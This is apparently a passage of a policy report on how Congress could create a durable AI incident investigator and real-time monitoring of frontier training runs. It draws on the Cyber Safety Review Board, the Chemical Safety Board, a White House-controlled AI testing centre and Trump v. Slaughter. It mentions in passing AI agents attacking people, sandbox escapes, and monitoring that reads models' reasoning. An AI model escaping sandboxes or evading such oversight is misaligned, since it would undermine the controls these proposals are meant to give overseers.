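The Microsoft case showed how much such a board could do without subpoenas. Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board's 2024 report called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also revealed that Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers got the key, realised that the evidence didn't support it, and left it uncorrected for months until the board had asked about it repeatedly. The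 company's president later told Congress that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem in the report.

On 20 January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees to stop "the misuse of resources". Members could reapply, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* reports that Huffman's memo did not name the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies.

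Although a new administration can reasonably want its own advisers, these members were partway through a major espionage case, and nobody had accused them of handling it badly. Huffman dismissed them without needing to revoke Biden's order. A president could empty an AI review panel created by executive order just as easily.

### The Chemical Safety Board's fight for funding

The Chemical Safety Board has lasted longer because Congress created it by statute. Trump's first-term budgets repeatedly proposed closing it, but Congress kept funding it. The White House proposed closing it again in its 2026 budget, arguing that the board duplicated work by the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA and recommended policies it had no power to enforce. Congress again funded the board, but the White House has also proposed no funding for 2027.

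Critics would have a weaker case that an AI investigator duplicates other agencies' work, since no federal agency regulates frontier models. The complaint about enforcement would still apply fully, because it treats an investigator's separation from regulators, which encourages candour, as a reason to close it.

The board has survived, but at times barely. For much of 2020 and 2021 it had a single member, and unfinished investigations piled up. A president who cannot abolish a board can still weaken it by leaving seats empty. The annual threat of closure also gives good investigators a reason to work elsewhere.

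### White House control of the testing centre

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the testing centre in 2025 and shifted its mission towards national security. He presented the change as a break with standards that held back innovators.

In June 2026 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it remove an announcement of its agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. A White House memo on national security that month listed the officials responsible for AI threats and left the centre out. The centre was still not publishing in November.

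In October, a White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to AI decisions, according to Reuters. On 8 November, Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to answer informally to one of its offices. The AP story relied on two anonymous former officials, but it is consistent with the October report.

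Some people see an advantage in the arrangement, since a unit close to the president might get more attention and money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it would be hard to tell if it did, because the public can no longer compare the centre's findings with developers' statements.

### The president's power to fire board members

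For 91 years, Congress protected independent agencies mainly by limiting the president's power to fire their members. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that President Roosevelt could not remove an FTC member merely because they disagreed, since the law required a reason such as neglect of duty. The Court allowed that limit because it considered the FTC's work mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning closer to the work of Congress and the courts than to the president's. Congress wrote similar limits into the laws on the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board.

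The Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so its members exercise executive power. Roberts added that an agency shielded from the president is still subject to politics, because Congress gains influence over it instead. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling upset more than a century of practice and left lower courts without a clear rule. On the same day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve keep their removal protection because of the central bank's distinct history.

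The decision soon affected the NTSB. In May 2025 the White House had fired its vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, in a brief email that gave no reason. In March 2026 it also fired Todd Inman, a Republican. By law the president's party may hold up to three of the five seats. Fortune (2026) reported that Inman's removal left two members from each party, counting a new member, and let Trump appoint a third Republican.

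Brown sued, and Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed the case on 31 October 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, reports that she accepted that Trump had broken the statute but held that the Constitution overrode it. She listed assisting law enforcement, issuing binding regulations and investigating accidents among the board's executive functions.

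The NTSB kept working throughout, and there is no evidence that the firings changed a finding. But members now know that they could be fired for an unwelcome conclusion. That matters more in AI than in most transport cases, because investigators might fault the government's own testing or a company close to the White House.

### What independence Congress could still provide

*Slaughter* left a little room for investigative bodies. The majority distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can simply help Congress legislate. A federal appeals court had drawn on the same idea in December 2025, noting that *Humphrey's Executor* treated only one of the FTC's powers, making reports for Congress, as quasi-legislative (Democracy Docket, 2025).

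A board that only investigated AI incidents and reported to Congress might therefore keep some protection. Its lawyers could point out that congressional committees also compel evidence. But Friedrich counted accident investigation as executive, and the Supreme Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, as the board would seem to do if it subpoenaed OpenAI. Congress could try to strengthen the board's case by leaving the attorney general to enforce its subpoenas, but the administration could then block an inquiry by declining to go to court.

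Congress could instead put the investigator in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. The head of that office serves for 15 years, and the president cannot fire them. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law, so such an investigator could publish findings but could not order a developer to pause a training run. Congress could also close the investigator by ending its funding, as it did with its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 after a change of majority.

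The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists tools that Congress can still use for a conventional board after the ruling. Congress can require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members before the board acts, or more than a bare majority for decisions. If a five-member board needed four votes, the president's three appointees would have to persuade someone from the other party.

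These rules can also stop an agency from working. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could not decide cases from 2017 to 2022 because it had too few members. An AI statute should have staff open a case whenever an incident meets the legal trigger, and should apply the higher threshold of four board votes to closing the case early or withholding the report. Vacancies would then make it harder to end an investigation early or keep its findings secret.

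A requirement to warn Congress before firing someone would help less. The law required 30 days' notice before the removal of an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without giving that notice. A judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

Real-time monitoring would be harder to protect from presidential control because an official who can hold a training run plainly exercises executive power. The president could fire that official for ordering a hold, or for refusing to order one. Congress could still have a federal judge, whom the president cannot remove, review any hold longer than 72 hours.

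### Votes in the new Congress

Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January, according to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours strong AI rules. If they all agreed, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House.

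President Trump's position therefore decides the outcome of most bills. In September, according to The Straits Times, he said AI's only necessary guardrail was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Yet within weeks his task force demanded immediate incident reports. This suggests that he objects less to giving the government information than to accepting binding limits, but nobody knows whether he would sign a bill creating an investigator.

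David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, warned officials that overzealous model testing could slow releases and hinder innovation, whoever oversaw it. This objection applies much more to monitoring training runs than to investigating incidents. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that rushing to regulate in an emergency session would lose the race with China. He wanted Congress to meet with AI executives instead.

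Those executives are less opposed than Johnson's argument implies. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. OpenAI has also urged officials to preserve the testing centre's power. However, Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He notes that examiners work inside banks only because the government requires it, and doubts that evaluators without that backing could resist pressure or job offers from a developer. Congress can test how firm the companies' support is by proposing a binding version to them.

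Some Republicans want more action on AI than their leaders do. Wiblin names Senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn. Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session on AI. Wiblin tentatively thinks that mandatory incident reporting to Congress and whistleblower protection could attract majorities large enough to override a veto. He does not list real-time monitoring among the measures that could attract such support.

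Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. Wiblin expects "ban superintelligence" to become the main slogan after another alarming incident, because it is easy to explain. Supporters of a ban may see an investigator as too little, and the two proposals compete for attention. But under a ban, someone would have to check what developers were training, so its supporters have good reason to back monitoring.

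Polls show broad support for rules in general. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. He does not give the polls' dates or wording. The first figure closely matches a Gallup survey from April and May 2025, in which 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules.

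Gallup asked this more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, so concern may have grown since. But the question did not mention government access to private companies, a new agency or its cost. Politicians can infer from the answers that voting for safety rules is unlikely to hurt them, but they can learn very little about which of the two measures voters would prefer.

### What could pass, and how it could be undone

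The investigator would be easier to create because it has a familiar model in the NTSB and two bills already propose something similar. On 24 September Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed a five-member board with subpoena power and a duty to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that the second bill came in November, after a series of technology outages. The new Congress would have to take up both bills again.

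There is no comparable bill for monitoring, and opponents have more to object to, including trade secrets, delays and competition with China. Its best chance of becoming compulsory may come after a worse incident. Wiblin expects the debate then to be angrier and less technical, with many more legislators who know little about AI, so he advises people to draft good laws now. His prediction is a guess, but Congress passed the law on investigating collapsed buildings little more than a year after the World Trade Center fell.

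Until then, a defence or spending bill is the most realistic route, because a president who vetoes one puts the military's budget or the whole government's funding at risk. The 2022 law on cyber incident reporting passed as part of a large spending bill. Wiblin thinks money for CAISSI is the most obvious AI item to attach. Congress could add a duty to report incidents and a small investigation unit at NIST without making the bill much more controversial. A president could still veto such a bill, as Trump did with the defence bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode him.

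| Route | Investigator | Real-time monitoring | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate law | Possible with Republican support, if Trump signs it | Unlikely without another serious incident | Repeal, lack of money or empty seats |
| Defence or spending bill | Incident reports and an investigation unit at NIST | Money for staff and a trial with willing developers | The money can run out; permanent provisions last until repeal |
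| Executive order | An expert panel without subpoenas | Voluntary access, or terms in federal contracts | A new order, or a memo dismissing the members |
| Company promises | Inquiries by invitation | Embedded evaluators | The company changes its mind |

The president could act fastest, by executive order. An order of 2 June 2026 created the voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to the National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing*. A similar order could set up a monitoring trial within months, but the next president could end it on the first day in office, as Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement for large training runs.

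### Features that help a body survive

A statute is the most useful protection, as the different fates of the Cyber Safety Review Board and the Chemical Safety Board show. It makes abolition a public decision that needs votes in both chambers, though the president could still appoint incapable people or interfere with their work.

Fees from developers would reduce the risk of the agency losing all its funding in the annual budget, but they would not protect it from a director who wanted to shut it down. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget. In February 2025 its acting director declined to request any for the next quarter and told staff to stop most of their work. An AI statute could require the agency to collect the fees and spend them on a minimum number of inspections or investigations, so that a director who refused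 would be breaking the law.

A narrow mandate makes neglect easier to spot. If the law requires an investigation of every sandbox escape that reaches another company, anyone can compare the number of escapes with the number of reports. A narrow mandate also attracts less opposition, because an investigator that only explains incidents threatens developers less than one that can also stop a release. This is a weaker reason, since a body with little power may also have few defenders. The White House used the Chemical Safety Board's lack of power as an argument for closing it.

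A legal duty to report to Congress on fixed dates would have made a difference at CAISSI, which officials could silence with an instruction because no law required it to publish. An investigator's statute could require a first factual report by a set date, perhaps 60 days after a case opens, to be sent to Congress and the White House at the same time. The NTSB already submits its budget requests to both at once, and no official may require prior approval. A director could still break such a rule, but Congress would notice the missing report within weeks. Legislators began asking about CAISSI's silence only in August, about two months after the halt.

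The most durable support for an AI incident investigator may come from companies that use its findings. Airlines and aircraft makers tolerate the NTSB's criticism partly because they need passengers to trust flying. Banks, hospitals and software companies that rely on AI agents would benefit from knowing why an agent attacked someone and whether the developer had fixed the cause, and insurers could use the same reports to set premiums. A credible investigator could also clear a developer of an unfair accusation and save it from answering the same questions for 15 state attorneys general, but it could publish proof of the developer's negligence too. The investigator should therefore not depend on developers alone to defend it.

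Monitoring would have fewer defenders, because its successes are mostly events that never happen and its reports would contain secrets. Its managers could publish the number of alerts and resulting pauses, and how many of those pauses proved justified. Without these figures, a few quiet years could make monitoring look like a waste of money, even if it had prevented an attack.

### Rules that outlive their technology

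A law that is hard to repeal is also hard to correct. In 1986, when few people kept emails on a server for more than 180 days, Congress let investigators obtain emails stored longer than that without a warrant. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that the government needed a warrant, but the clause remained law long after most people had begun keeping years of email online.

AI rules could become outdated much faster. The 10^26 FLOP threshold from 2023 is already a weak guide to what reinforcement learning adds to a model, and a requirement to read models' reasoning would stop working if the models no longer wrote it down.

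An expiry date would force Congress to review the programme, but it could end a useful programme by accident. A 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats lapsed in September 2025 during a budget dispute, even though both parties supported it. It would be safer to require an independent review every two or three years and keep the programme running until Congress votes to change or end it.

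Monitoring needs more flexibility than investigation. An investigator's basic duties of preserving evidence, questioning witnesses and publishing causes would make sense for almost any future model, so Congress could make them permanent. For monitoring, Congress could permanently fix who has access, how they must protect secrets and who can order a pause. The agency should choose the signals and thresholds, publish its reasons and revise them at least once a year. A hostile administration could set the thresholds so high that they covered no developers, so the statute should also set a minimum, such as continuous monitoring of at least the three developers that spend the most on training.
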